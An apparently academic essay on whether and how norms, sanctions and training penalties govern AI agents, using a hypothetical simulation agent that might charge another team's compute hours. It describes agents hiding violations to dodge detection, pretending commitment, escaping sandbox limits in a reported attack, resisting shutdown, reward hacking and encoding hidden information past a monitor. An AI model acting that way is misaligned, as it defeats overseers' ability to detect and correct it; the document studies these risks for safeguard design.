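On functional accounts, whether an agent is subject to a norm depends on the norm's role in its decisions. The agent is subject to the norm if it represents the norm as applying to its actions and weighs it against its goals. It needs neither an internal alarm at violations nor an absolute bar on them. This lets us say that some agents in the Hugging Face attack broke a rule they were subject to. But the account may be too generous, because it also includes an agent that represents and weighs a ban purely as information about what a scorer will detect.

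Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) give a worked example in *Normative active inference*. Active inference is a theory from the life sciences in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to produce the observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. The researchers considered three ways to represent a law in such a model. The law could change what the agent prefers, change how likely the agent thinks it is to get what it prefers, or set a context that determines which of several preferences applies. They chose context, which works like the season for someone who prefers ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter.

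In their simulation, a self-driving car in the left lane decides whether to move to the right. A full line between the lanes forbids crossing and a dashed line permits it, but when a siren sounds, the law requires the car to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers ran seven combinations of lines and sirens. With a full line and no siren, the car stayed in its lane. With a full line and a siren, it crossed, although other drivers honked. When the line changed from full to dashed partway through, the car waited for the dashes if there was no siren and crossed early if there was one. It also became more confident about what to do once a siren made the situation clear.

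The result is limited because the researchers set the car's preferences by hand. They gave it a mild preference for the right lane in normal traffic, a much stronger one in an emergency, and a preference against honking that stays the same in both. Constant and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of principle. They acknowledge that they designed the model for one task and that it doesn't learn from experience. The simulation shows that researchers can write a conflict between two laws into an agent's preferences, but the car didn't work out for itself which law takes priority.

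These are also the car's only preferences. In normal traffic, then, it seems that only the prospect of other drivers honking keeps it from crossing a solid line. In Hart's terms, it lacks the internal point of view towards that rule. The duty to make way works differently, because the siren changes the car's preferences.

Sarma would not accept either as a case of being governed by a norm. She discusses active inference in an appendix and says that holding back for a better expected result is still optimisation. A functionalist can answer that a driver who weighs the siren against the line is doing what the law requires, and that nothing more is needed.

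### If the sceptic is right

Sarma's conclusion could be true even if her proof fails. If it is true, neither the ban nor the subgoal is a norm for the simulation agent. The sentence "do not use other teams' allocations" and the line in its plan about 60 missing hours both help cause what it does. If they conflict and the agent charges another team, the subgoal has had the stronger effect. The agent hasn't disobeyed anyone, and leaving the form blank wouldn't have been irrational.

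The ban and the subgoal would still differ for people, because the ban sets a standard for them and the shortage of 60 hours does not. The ban still binds the research group, which has to keep its agent off other teams' accounts. Administrators can also use the ban to judge that a job was wrong, even if it doesn't govern the agent, since Sarma distinguishes being governed by a norm from merely being open to evaluation by one.

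On this view, the group would either repeat the ban or change the task, depending on which affects the agent more. Stating the ban more prominently might make a forbidden job less likely, and allocating 160 hours would too.

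## What a sanction does to an agent that reasons from ends to means

The research group could also back its ban with a penalty. Suppose it tells the simulation agent that it will lose something if an administrator finds one of its jobs on another team's account. The agent's reasoning then gains a third line:

- The agent aims to get 60 more hours.
- If it charges its jobs to another team, it will get them.
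- If it does this and an administrator notices, it will pay a penalty.

The new line leaves the other two unchanged, but the agent now has to weigh the disadvantages of this means against its benefits. Even someone who denies that norms can govern an AI agent can accept this, because the agent needs only a belief about what will happen.

### How large the penalty has to be

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else but face different benefits and costs, whereas other theories of crime looked for something unusual in the offender, such as heredity or upbringing. In his model, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of their time and resources. This theory is easy to apply to an AI agent because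 it doesn't require guilt or fear.

Let Y be what the offender gets from the offence, f the penalty in the same units, p the probability that the offender pays it, and U the utility of each result. The expected utility of the offence is then:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average result, this simplifies to Y − pf. If G is how much more the offence would bring than the best lawful alternative, before any penalty, the offence pays when:

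G > p × f

Suppose that finishing by Friday is worth 100 to the simulation agent. Its chance of finishing is 0.3 without the extra hours, perhaps because the group would accept a lower resolution, and 0.9 with them, because the cluster could still go down. Obeying the ban is therefore worth 30 and breaking it is worth 90 before any penalty, so the gain from breaking it, G, is 60. If administrators notice one forbidden job in five, the penalty must exceed 60 ÷ 0.2, or 300, to deter the agent, which is three times the value of the task.

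The required penalty also depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose it has time either to apply for more hours or to charge the other team, and the administrators approve 60 per cent of applications. Applying is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30, or 66, so breaking the ban gains the agent only 24. At the other extreme, if the agent can't finish at all without the hours, breaking the ban gains it 90.

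| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the agent can apply for hours (gain 24) | Penalty needed in the original example (gain 60) | Penalty needed if the task is otherwise impossible (gain 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 480 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 300 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 67 | 100 |

Becker similarly expected higher lawful incomes to reduce crime. But if the agent still has time to charge the other team after the administrators refuse its application, its gain goes back up to 60, and a penalty of 120 no longer deters it.

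These figures assume that the group can take 300 from the agent, but the agent may have nothing to lose except its task. If administrators cancel the task whenever they catch the agent, breaking the ban is worth 90 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of detection. This is less than the 30 it gets by obeying only if p is above two-thirds. If p is 0.2, breaking the ban is worth 72, more than twice the value of obeying. And if the task is impossible by lawful means, obeying is worth nothing, so any chance of escaping detection makes breaking the ban worth more. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in roughly this position, since their tasks were impossible and they stood to lose only a pass.

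Becker points out that a risk-neutral offender responds only to the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. A penalty of 6,000 with a detection probability of 0.01 deters as well as a penalty of 300 with a probability of 0.2. Because it costs money to catch people, the cheapest policy for such offenders is to catch almost nobody and punish very severely. That policy doesn't work on an agent that can lose only its task, because cancelling the task is the worst penalty it can face. To deter such an agent, the administrators have to catch it more often or make obeying more worthwhile.

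Judges commonly say that the chance of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment. In Becker's model, this holds for offenders who like risk, while those who dislike risk respond more to severity. For an agent that can lose only its task, the chance of detection would matter more than severity, whatever its attitude to risk.

Punishment can also harm people other than the offender. Becker observes that somebody else receives the money from a fine, whereas society has to pay for a prison's guards and buildings. Cancelling the simulations is more like prison because the group loses its results too, so it may be tempted not to punish the agent. Becker's p is the chance of conviction, so only violations that lead to a penalty count. If the group forgives half of the violations that administrators notice, p falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the necessary penalty doubles to 600.

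### Avoiding the penalty as a new subgoal

If a penalty would set back the agent's goal, avoiding the penalty is a means to that goal and so becomes another subgoal. The agent can avoid the penalty by obeying the ban, or by charging the other team and making sure nobody notices.

Suppose the penalty is 400, which is enough to deter open violations when the chance of detection is 0.2. Breaking the ban is then worth 90 − 80, or 10, while complying is worth 30. If the agent can cut the chance of detection to 0.05 by giving its job a misleading name, a hidden violation is worth 90 − 20, or 70. That beats complying unless hiding the job lowers that value by 40 or more.

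A harsher penalty helps here, but it also gives an agent that is going to break the ban anyway more reason to hide. With a penalty of 1,000, a hidden violation is worth only 40, so the agent will comply if hiding the job reduces that value by more than 10. Cutting detection from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the agent's expected penalty by 60 when the penalty is 400, and by 150 when it is 1,000. Raising the penalty could therefore lead to fewer violations that are each harder to find. If the administrators then see fewer forbidden jobs, they can't easily tell how much of the fall is due to obedience and how much to better hiding.

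Many of the ExploitGym agents responded to the threat of failure by trying to learn what the scorer could detect. The group could add a separate penalty for concealment, but that penalty would apply only if somebody discovered what the agent had hidden.

### Good conduct as a means

Compliance can become a subgoal for agents with very different final goals. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that filing taxes "may be a fairly convergent instrumental goal" for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. Where authorities enforce rules well, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to run simulations have the same reason to obey them.

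This kind of obedience lasts only while the expected penalty outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. With a penalty of 400, the simulation agent keeps to the ban as long as the chance of detection is above 0.15. If some administrators go on holiday and the chance falls to 0.1, the expected penalty drops to 40 and the agent charges the other team, even though neither its goal nor its view of the ban has changed.

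Bostrom gives an extreme version of this. We might be able to arrange things so that a superintelligent agent can best calculate digits of pi by promoting human welfare or acting morally. But if it later expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He concludes that it is dangerous to rely on such motives to keep future superintelligent systems safe. Deterrence seems especially fragile when an agent's power is growing, because people may become less able to detect what it does and to penalise it.

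The simulation agent can't outgrow the cluster's administrators in this way. They could hold it to the ban indefinitely if they kept up their checks, much as tax authorities do with people who don't want to pay. But monitoring sometimes lapses for ordinary reasons. For example, OpenAI had turned off one of its monitoring systems for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

In the same paper, Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if others can't trust it to keep its side. It may therefore have an instrumental reason to adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. If the administrators gave extra hours only to agents that respected the ban for its own sake, an agent that could alter its goals would have a reason to become one of them. It might then go on obeying after the checks stopped. But if the administrators couldn't verify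 the change, the agent would do better to pretend, since it would get the extra hours and could still break the ban when nobody was looking.

### Fines, prices and the cost of failing

In Becker's formula, a fine and a fee of the same size have the same effect if people are equally likely to pay them, and Becker sometimes calls a punishment a "price". In a 1984 article, the American legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a sanction, which is a penalty for doing what is forbidden, from a price, which is a payment for doing what is permitted. Hart similarly distinguished a fine from a tax.

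*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) suggests that people can respond to a fine much as they would to a price. It reports a 20-week field experiment in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres of 10 shekels (a little under three dollars) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels.

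Late arrivals at the six centres with the fine roughly doubled, from an average of 8 per centre each week before the fine to about 16 during it. Becker's condition predicts a decrease, because lateness now cost more and parents were certain to pay. The average didn't fall back after the researchers removed the fine at the start of week 17, and it was nearly 19 over the last four weeks. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average went from 10 to about 9 and then 8.

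Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what parents learned from the fine. The contract hadn't mentioned lateness, so parents could fear that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as expelling the child. Once the centre announced a fine, they had reason to believe the fine was the worst that could happen. They still had reason to believe this after the centre dropped the fine, so they kept coming late.

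If this explanation is right, the same could happen with an AI agent that has no social feelings. Suppose the group bans the use of other teams' hours without naming a penalty. The agent thinks the penalty is equally likely to be 800 or nothing, which averages 400. It has a 0.2 chance of being caught, so its expected penalty is 80, and it keeps to the ban. The group then announces a penalty of 100. The expected penalty falls to 20, and the agent breaks the ban. If the group later withdraws the penalty without saying what will replace it, an agent that remembers the announcement may still expect a penalty of no more than 100.

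Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe a different explanation, in which the fine made the extra care something parents could buy and crowded out the social motives that had kept them punctual. An agent could respond this way only if it had such a motive to begin with. An agent that left other teams' accounts alone because it respected their claims might stop doing so once the group set a fixed penalty for each violation.

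Under either explanation, a small penalty can be worse than none, though Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would stop all parents from coming late. The offence and the fine in their study were both mild, so the result is better evidence about small penalties than about sanctions in general.

An agent also loses something if it ignores a technical norm, such as "if you want to finish by Friday, you must get 60 more hours". By leaving its application form blank, the simulation agent gives up its chance of getting the hours and becomes more likely to miss the deadline. Nobody imposes this loss or receives a payment for it, so it is neither a sanction nor a price. The agent can't avoid it by hiding what it has done, and the administrators can't waive it as they could a penalty, though they could remove the shortage by granting more hours.

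A sanction has to outweigh this natural loss. Giving up the forbidden hours lowers the agent's expected result from 90 to 30, whether or not anybody is watching. The group's penalty harms the agent only if somebody catches it and carries out the threat. So when the loss and the penalty are the same size, the loss influences the agent more.

### What an agent needs before a threat can work

According to Sifakis (2026) in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, properties such as being responsible or ethical require an agent to act intentionally, answer for its actions, understand and respect the norms that apply to it, and bear the consequences of what it does. He holds that people meet these conditions and current AI systems don't. Deterrence requires less. The agent must have something to lose, foresee the loss, have some continuity between the act and the penalty, and face a penalty that depends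 on what it did, but it needn't respect the norm or feel responsible.

An AI agent's goals determine what it has to lose. Bostrom argues that an agent can value its survival purely as a means, because it can do more for its goal if it still exists. A threat to shut down the simulation agent would therefore give it some reason to comply before Friday. If the agent cares only about this deadline, the threat would give it no reason to comply on Saturday, and an administrator who finds the forbidden job over the weekend could not take away anything the agent still values. An agent with longer-term goals would be easier to deter, though the convergence thesis suggests that it would also have more reason to acquire resources.

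Copying weakens the threat further. Bostrom points out that software agents can copy themselves exactly, so an agent may have little reason to preserve one particular copy. If the group deletes the copy that charged the other team, and another copy finishes the simulations with the stolen hours, the deletion hasn't stopped the agent from reaching its goal. To deter the agent, the group would have to threaten the goal itself, for example by warning that it will discard any results produced with another team's hours.

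A threat deters an agent only if the agent foresees the penalty when it chooses what to do and this affects its choice. If it has dropped the warning from its working memory, as Yue's email agent may have done with her instruction to wait, the penalty can't deter it. Punishment can also work without foresight. Gneezy and Rustichini summarise psychological research in which bad consequences reduce the behaviour that precedes them, especially when the consequences are certain and immediate, and note that this research rarely treats foresight as the cause. An agent that acts on a trained habit would have to change in this way, through penalties in training.

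A human offender is usually the same person who later serves the sentence. An AI agent might commit an offence in one run, and the group might then reduce the allocation for the next. If the agent has a different task in the later run and no memory of the earlier one, it can't learn anything from the penalty. The threat could still deter the agent in the earlier run, but only if its goals included the success of the later one. An agent with memory can also learn how often administrators carry out their threats, which may make it more or less cautious.

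How well a penalty deters depends partly on how accurately administrators apply it. Suppose they penalise 20 per cent of agents that break the ban, but also 5 per cent of those that keep to it, because of mislabelled accounts. Breaking the ban then raises an agent's risk of being penalised by only 15 percentage points. To outweigh a gain of 60, the penalty has to exceed 60 ÷ 0.15, or 400, instead of the 300 needed if no obedient agents were penalised. If administrators were as likely to penalise obedient agents as disobedient ones, no penalty would deter any agent, however severe.

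### Language models in public-goods games

Researchers have begun to use the public-goods game, a standard experiment from economics, to test whether language models respond to sanctions. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so the group earns the most if everybody contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens. In some versions, players can then pay to punish one another.

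Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's pot. The researchers multiplied each pot by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or use to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

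By Becker's condition, a few tokens spent on punishment could have deterred free riding in this game. If all seven agents joined the group with sanctions, each token contributed would return about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so an agent that contributed nothing would end up with about 15.4 more tokens than if it had contributed all 20. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained. But each of the six would keep more tokens by leaving the punishment to the others.

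In the earlier human experiment used for comparison, players contributed 18.3 tokens on average and gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models rewarded more often than they punished. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.71 tokens and almost always chose the group with sanctions, but gave only 0.06 punishments per reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly punished and earned more per round than any other model tested. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence, since the models may simply favour positive interactions.

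Some of the models' written reasoning suggests a little more understanding than this. Llama wrote that a large contribution might "influence others' decisions regarding rewards and punishments". OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini wrote that, without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. It chose the group without sanctions in 72 per cent of cases and contributed only 5.39 tokens on average. It may have been avoiding punishment by going where nobody could punish it, rather than by complying or concealing its behaviour. But agents whose contributions fell over time also tended to write that they preferred a simpler choice, so o1-mini may not have been trying to escape punishment.

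Because the agents chose their own group, the experiment can't show how much the sanctions changed their behaviour. Llama might have contributed as much without them. The agents also remembered only the last five rounds, and the researchers changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could track a persistent free rider from one round to the next.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared games with and without a punishment stage, using six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, and each agent could pay one token to take three from another. In comparable human experiments, punishment raised last-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. With the models, punishment lowered these contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

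The agents may still have been sensitive to punishment, because several versions punished the wrong players. Those with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more, so contributing less would have been a sensible response. The 32-billion-parameter version punished low contributors more, but contributions still fell by half a token. Teo warns that these patterns changed with the wording and need replication. The program that read the models' answers also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't interpret an answer, so the agents may have punished more than the figures show.

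The models also seemed to lack the foresight that deterrence requires. In related tests of the same game, they didn't reduce their contributions when told that a round was the last, although a player who looks ahead has less reason to cooperate when no rounds follow. More capable models may behave differently. Teo describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. The Qwen 2.5 models are small and old by current standards. The models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested in early 2025 are also old, though some are much larger.

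Neither experiment varied the chance of detection, because the agents could see what everyone had contributed. A closer test of Becker's condition would give an agent a task and a forbidden shortcut, then vary the chance of detection and the size of the penalty separately. If the agent is risk-neutral and has enough to lose, it should respond the same way whenever the product of the two is the same.

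Teo tested whether the name of a penalty matters by calling the same deduction a "punishment", a "fee", a "deduction" or "points". If the models treated a fee as the price of keeping their tokens, they should have contributed less when they read that word. The 14-billion-parameter model did, contributing 7.73 tokens in the last round under "fee" and 10.70 under "punishment". The 7-billion-parameter model did the opposite, contributing 16.03 under "fee" and 12.57 under "punishment", so the words had no consistent effect. Of the 16 combinations of model size and name that Teo reports, only the 7-billion-parameter model under "fee" contributed more than it did without punishment, by less than half a token. Models that respond so little to punishment are poor subjects for testing whether an AI agent distinguishes a sanction from a price.

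## Rules and penalties built into artificial agents

A threat works only on an agent that responds to threats. The research group could instead build its ban into the cluster or the agent itself. People who design artificial agents distinguish between applying a norm by regimentation, which makes the forbidden act impossible, and by enforcement, which leaves the act possible and responds to violations with sanctions.

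### Blocking an act or penalising it

The administrators could regiment the ban by having the cluster reject any job that a team charges to someone else's account. The simulation agent's belief that it can get 60 hours this way would then be false, and an agent that knew this would have no reason to try. Under enforcement the belief stays true, but the agent also has to consider what happens if someone notices. In both cases the agent still wants 60 more hours, so it will look for them elsewhere.

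Designers can also regiment a norm inside the agent, which means building the agent so that it can't violate the norm. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes several older designs that do this. One discards any action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. Another rewrites the agent's library of plans when a new prohibition arrives, suppressing plans that contain the forbidden action. A third keeps the agent from selecting desires that conflict with a norm. Only the third could stop the agent from adopting a subgoal. If a norm forbade having more than 100 hours, the agent would not adopt the aim of getting 60 more, so it would not fill in the permitted application form either.

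Regimentation guarantees compliance, but it greatly restricts what an agent can decide for itself, as Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) point out in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*. A cluster that rejects every job on another team's account also rejects one that the other team has agreed to. The guarantee is also limited to acts that the designers thought of and can recognise. The simulation agent might ask the other team's agent to submit the job, and the cluster would accept it. OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone and without internet access, but many of them got round both restrictions.

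If Korsgaard is right that a principle can guide us only if we can violate it, a perfectly regimented ban doesn't guide the agent, because the agent can't break it. The agent has to plan around the ban as it does around other facts about the cluster, such as processor speed.

### A planner that weighs goals against norms

Shams and colleagues designed a planning program that can break norms and counts the cost of doing so. They started from STRIPS, a planning language of 1971 that describes each action by what must be true before it and what it makes true. They added durations, several goals and a set of norms. Each goal has a value. Each norm either requires or forbids an action, and it has a triggering action, a deadline and a cost. The program generates the possible plans and scores each one:

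Score = values of the goals achieved − costs of the norms violated

In their example, the program plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within three units of time after detecting a shock, and each violation costs 5. (Another requires the agent to stop the water supply soon after it detects poison.) The program finds three plans:

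| Goals achieved | Norms violated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | None | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | Shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | None | 43 |

The program derives the evacuation step itself, because a camp needs a shelter and a shelter needs an area that is secure and empty. The agent can begin an evacuation only after it detects a shock, and detecting a shock also triggers the ban on building. Detection takes one unit of time, evacuating takes five and securing the area takes three, so the ban expires before the agent starts to build. The plan that scores 33 goes wrong because every newly detected shock starts a new ban.

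The best plan here happens to obey both norms. If it weren't available, the program would choose the plan with two violations, since 33 is more than 25. Shams and colleagues accept such results because they think an agent may be better off violating a norm that would make an important goal impossible. To rule them out here, designers would have to meet the deterrence condition for certain detection by setting the penalty for each violation above 9, so that two penalties outweighed the value of the camp.

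The program deducts a penalty for every violation, whether or not anybody notices, so it gains nothing by hiding one, unlike an agent that fears only getting caught. But this works only as long as the program checks its plans against a list of norms that it can't change.

The norms in this model also apply to actions, not to states of the world. They could forbid an agent from charging another team's account, but could not forbid it from having more than 100 hours, so they restrict how it pursues a subgoal but not the subgoal itself. Shams and colleagues suggest adding norms about states in future work.

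They present the program as a proof of concept, and it would be hard to transfer to agents built on language models. Such an agent usually writes one plan or a few and doesn't have to score any of them, so a list of norms with penalties would be just another part of its instructions.

### Agents that decide whether to punish

In the earthquake example, the penalty for a violation is always the same. Yan and colleagues argue that a sanction should also depend on the context, and they extended a programming language for norms so that agents can decide when to impose a sanction. In their example, an agent, Alice, must bring about a result within three seconds. If she doesn't, a separate rule checks whether she is in an emergency and creates a fine only if she isn't. A further norm can oblige another agent, Bob, to collect the fine within two seconds. If he fails, the program specifies his removal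 from the system. As in Kelsen's account of law, the norm about the fine binds the official who has to collect it.

On the cluster, an administrator's agent could check whether somebody had mislabelled an account before it took away the simulation agent's hours. This would respect von Wright's distinction between disobeying an order and failing to carry it out. Penalties would also deter better, because obedient agents would be penalised by mistake less often.

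Yan and colleagues apply their language to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and other liquids. Each filling station has one agent that controls it and another that controls its valve. If the valve agent's record becomes too poor, the station agent corrects its estimate of how fast the liquid flows. After three bad fillings in a row, the station agent starts a cleaning procedure. After five, the agent in charge of the plant can stop sending orders to that station or call for a repair.

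Yan and colleagues call all these measures punishments, but some look more like maintenance. Cleaning a clogged valve makes sense whether or not anyone has broken a norm, and the valve agent doesn't seem to lose anything it was aiming for. Withholding orders would be a sanction for an agent that aimed to receive them. The case study shows that programmers can write context into the rules, but it is weaker evidence that such rules improve behaviour, since Yan and colleagues leave the real-plant trial to future work.

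### Penalties and limits in training

The planner and the yoghurt plant both depend on somebody writing norms in a form that the agent can reason with. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries different actions and the training process strengthens those that lead to more reward. The simplest way to include a prohibition is to add a penalty term, an amount that developers subtract from the reward when a specified thing happens:

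Reward − λ × cost

Here the cost might be 1 for each forbidden job, and the number λ (lambda) sets its weight. Suppose developers train an agent on many tasks like the simulations, again with an average reward of 30 for obeying the ban and 90 for breaking it. If the agent breaks the ban in a fraction q of its tasks, its average reward after penalties is 30 + (60 − λ)q. The agent therefore does best by always breaking the ban when λ is below 60 and never breaking it when λ is above 60. As with a threatened penalty, λ has to be larger if some violations go unnoticed.

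A penalty large enough for one task can be too small for another. With λ at 100, an agent that counts every violation would obey the ban in these tasks, but not in tasks worth ten times as much. If developers make λ very large to be safe, the agent may learn to avoid anything that resembles a violation, including permitted jobs on shared accounts.

Developers can avoid choosing λ directly by setting a limit on violations:

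Maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

If the limit d is 0.1, the agent may submit an average of one forbidden job per ten tasks. Its best policy is to use the whole allowance, which earns an average reward of 36. Making every task ten times more valuable does not raise the limit. This partly answers Sarma's objection that a big enough reward can outweigh any penalty.

But a limit on the average works like a quota. The agent does best by saving its violations for the tasks where they gain it the most, which may be the ones where the ban matters most to other teams. Setting d to zero removes the quota, at least for violations that the software measures. More generally, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note in *Conservative Agency* that we can't assume designers can specify every relevant constraint.

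### Penalising changes in power

Turner and colleagues proposed a penalty that doesn't require a list of forbidden acts. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve goals other than the one it has been set. Designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Q_i(∅) is what it could expect if it did nothing now and then pursued the goal. The penalty adds up the differences:

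Penalty(a) = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|

New reward = reward − λ × Penalty(a) / Σ Q_i(∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could expect to score 40 and 60 on them if it did nothing. If getting 60 more hours would raise these scores to 60 and 80, the penalty is the total increase, 40. Dividing by 100 gives 0.4, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.27 of a reward of 1.

This is close to a direct response to the convergence thesis. Computing time helps with many different goals, which makes it a shared subgoal and also means that gaining it changes many of the Q values. The designers don't have to foresee that the agent will seek computing time in particular.

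The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that people will shut down unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to achieve almost anything, so if the method penalised only losses, the agent could resist shutdown without penalty.

The experiments used small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without causing side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it could not be retrieved. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, even though none of them described what to avoid. But side effects returned when the penalty weight λ was too small, and when it was above 1 the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to do anything else.

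The basic version also failed the off-switch test. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 on that goal. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent has avoided shutdown. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes over several steps, but the agent would need a model of its environment that can predict them.

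The method has a further problem for the simulation agent, because it measures how much power the agent gains but doesn't count whose resources it uses or what the other team loses. It could even favour the forbidden route. If the administrators approve the agent's application, the agent has 60 hours it could spend on anything, so its power increases. A job charged to the other team uses up the hours immediately and may leave the agent no more powerful than before. The method therefore seems better suited to stopping an agent from stockpiling resources than to protecting other people's.

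Turner (2022) reports in his later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the method also worked in more complex environments without making the agent worse at its main task. Even so, he says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. The thesis also contains his power-seeking theorem.

### Learning rules that have exceptions

Penalty terms and written norms have different weaknesses, and some researchers combine them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) compares a learning agent to Pinocchio, who does whatever brings a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket to tell him right from wrong. Systems that reason from written norms are easy to inspect but struggle in large and uncertain environments. Systems that learn from penalties adapt well, but we can't be sure what they have learned or whether they could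 deliberately violate a norm.

Alcaraz's design pairs a learning agent with a set of advisers, which represent people who have a stake in what the agent does and may disagree with one another. The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current context, and a separate reasoning program works out which arguments stand. Its verdict guides what the agent learns. People can inspect the arguments behind each verdict, although they can't read the learned behaviour directly. Writing all the arguments by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

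An agent can get around a norm that has exceptions by making one of them apply. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In Yan and colleagues' example, Alice could escape her fine by getting into an emergency. If the cluster let teams borrow hours whenever their own account was suspended, the simulation agent might learn a new subgoal, which is to get its account suspended so that the ban stops applying. Penalizing or limiting violations would have no effect, because the agent would never break the ban.

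Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance and tests them in situations that differ in whether the agent or something else makes the norm inapplicable, and whether the agent could have reached its goal without avoiding the norm. Norm avoidance can be hard to distinguish from legitimate use of an exception. An agent that asks the other team for permission is also trying to make the ban inapplicable, which is what the group would want it to do. To tell the two cases apart, designers have to know what the exception is for.

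### Training without distant rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. If the simulation agent gives its jobs misleading names on Monday and finishes on Friday with stolen hours, training can strengthen both steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that cuts this connection. Their name for it stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods value an action differently:

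- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now

In MONA, the approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful an action will be, made without seeing its results. An agent trained this way can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer. MONA applies Fourie's advice to shorten planning horizons more selectively, by shortening the period over which training counts rewards and relying on the overseer for foresight.

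Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA changes what they call an agent's control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly would let the agent score higher. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present situation, its present reward and the overseer's approval. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that misleads the overseer about a single step.

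The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In one, an agent in a grid world had to push a single block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the block fall in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then put both blocks in the hole for a double reward, but the MONA agent didn't. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' better ones.

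In the remaining experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed the nationality on the form, but the MONA model's did not. Penalising the visible signs of a subgoal may therefore remove those signs while leaving the subgoal in place.

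But the monitor probably didn't cause the hiding in this case. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge several limits of MONA. It doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step, and for the simulation agent, charging the other team could be a single step. MONA removes an incentive that comes from training, but the agent may still have multi-step plans of its own, since a model might have acquired a character that pursues them. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The overseer has to judge a step without looking at its results. When the researchers based approval on how a second, unchanging model would complete the loan task, the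 agent learned to pass the nationality to that model, and the cheating returned.

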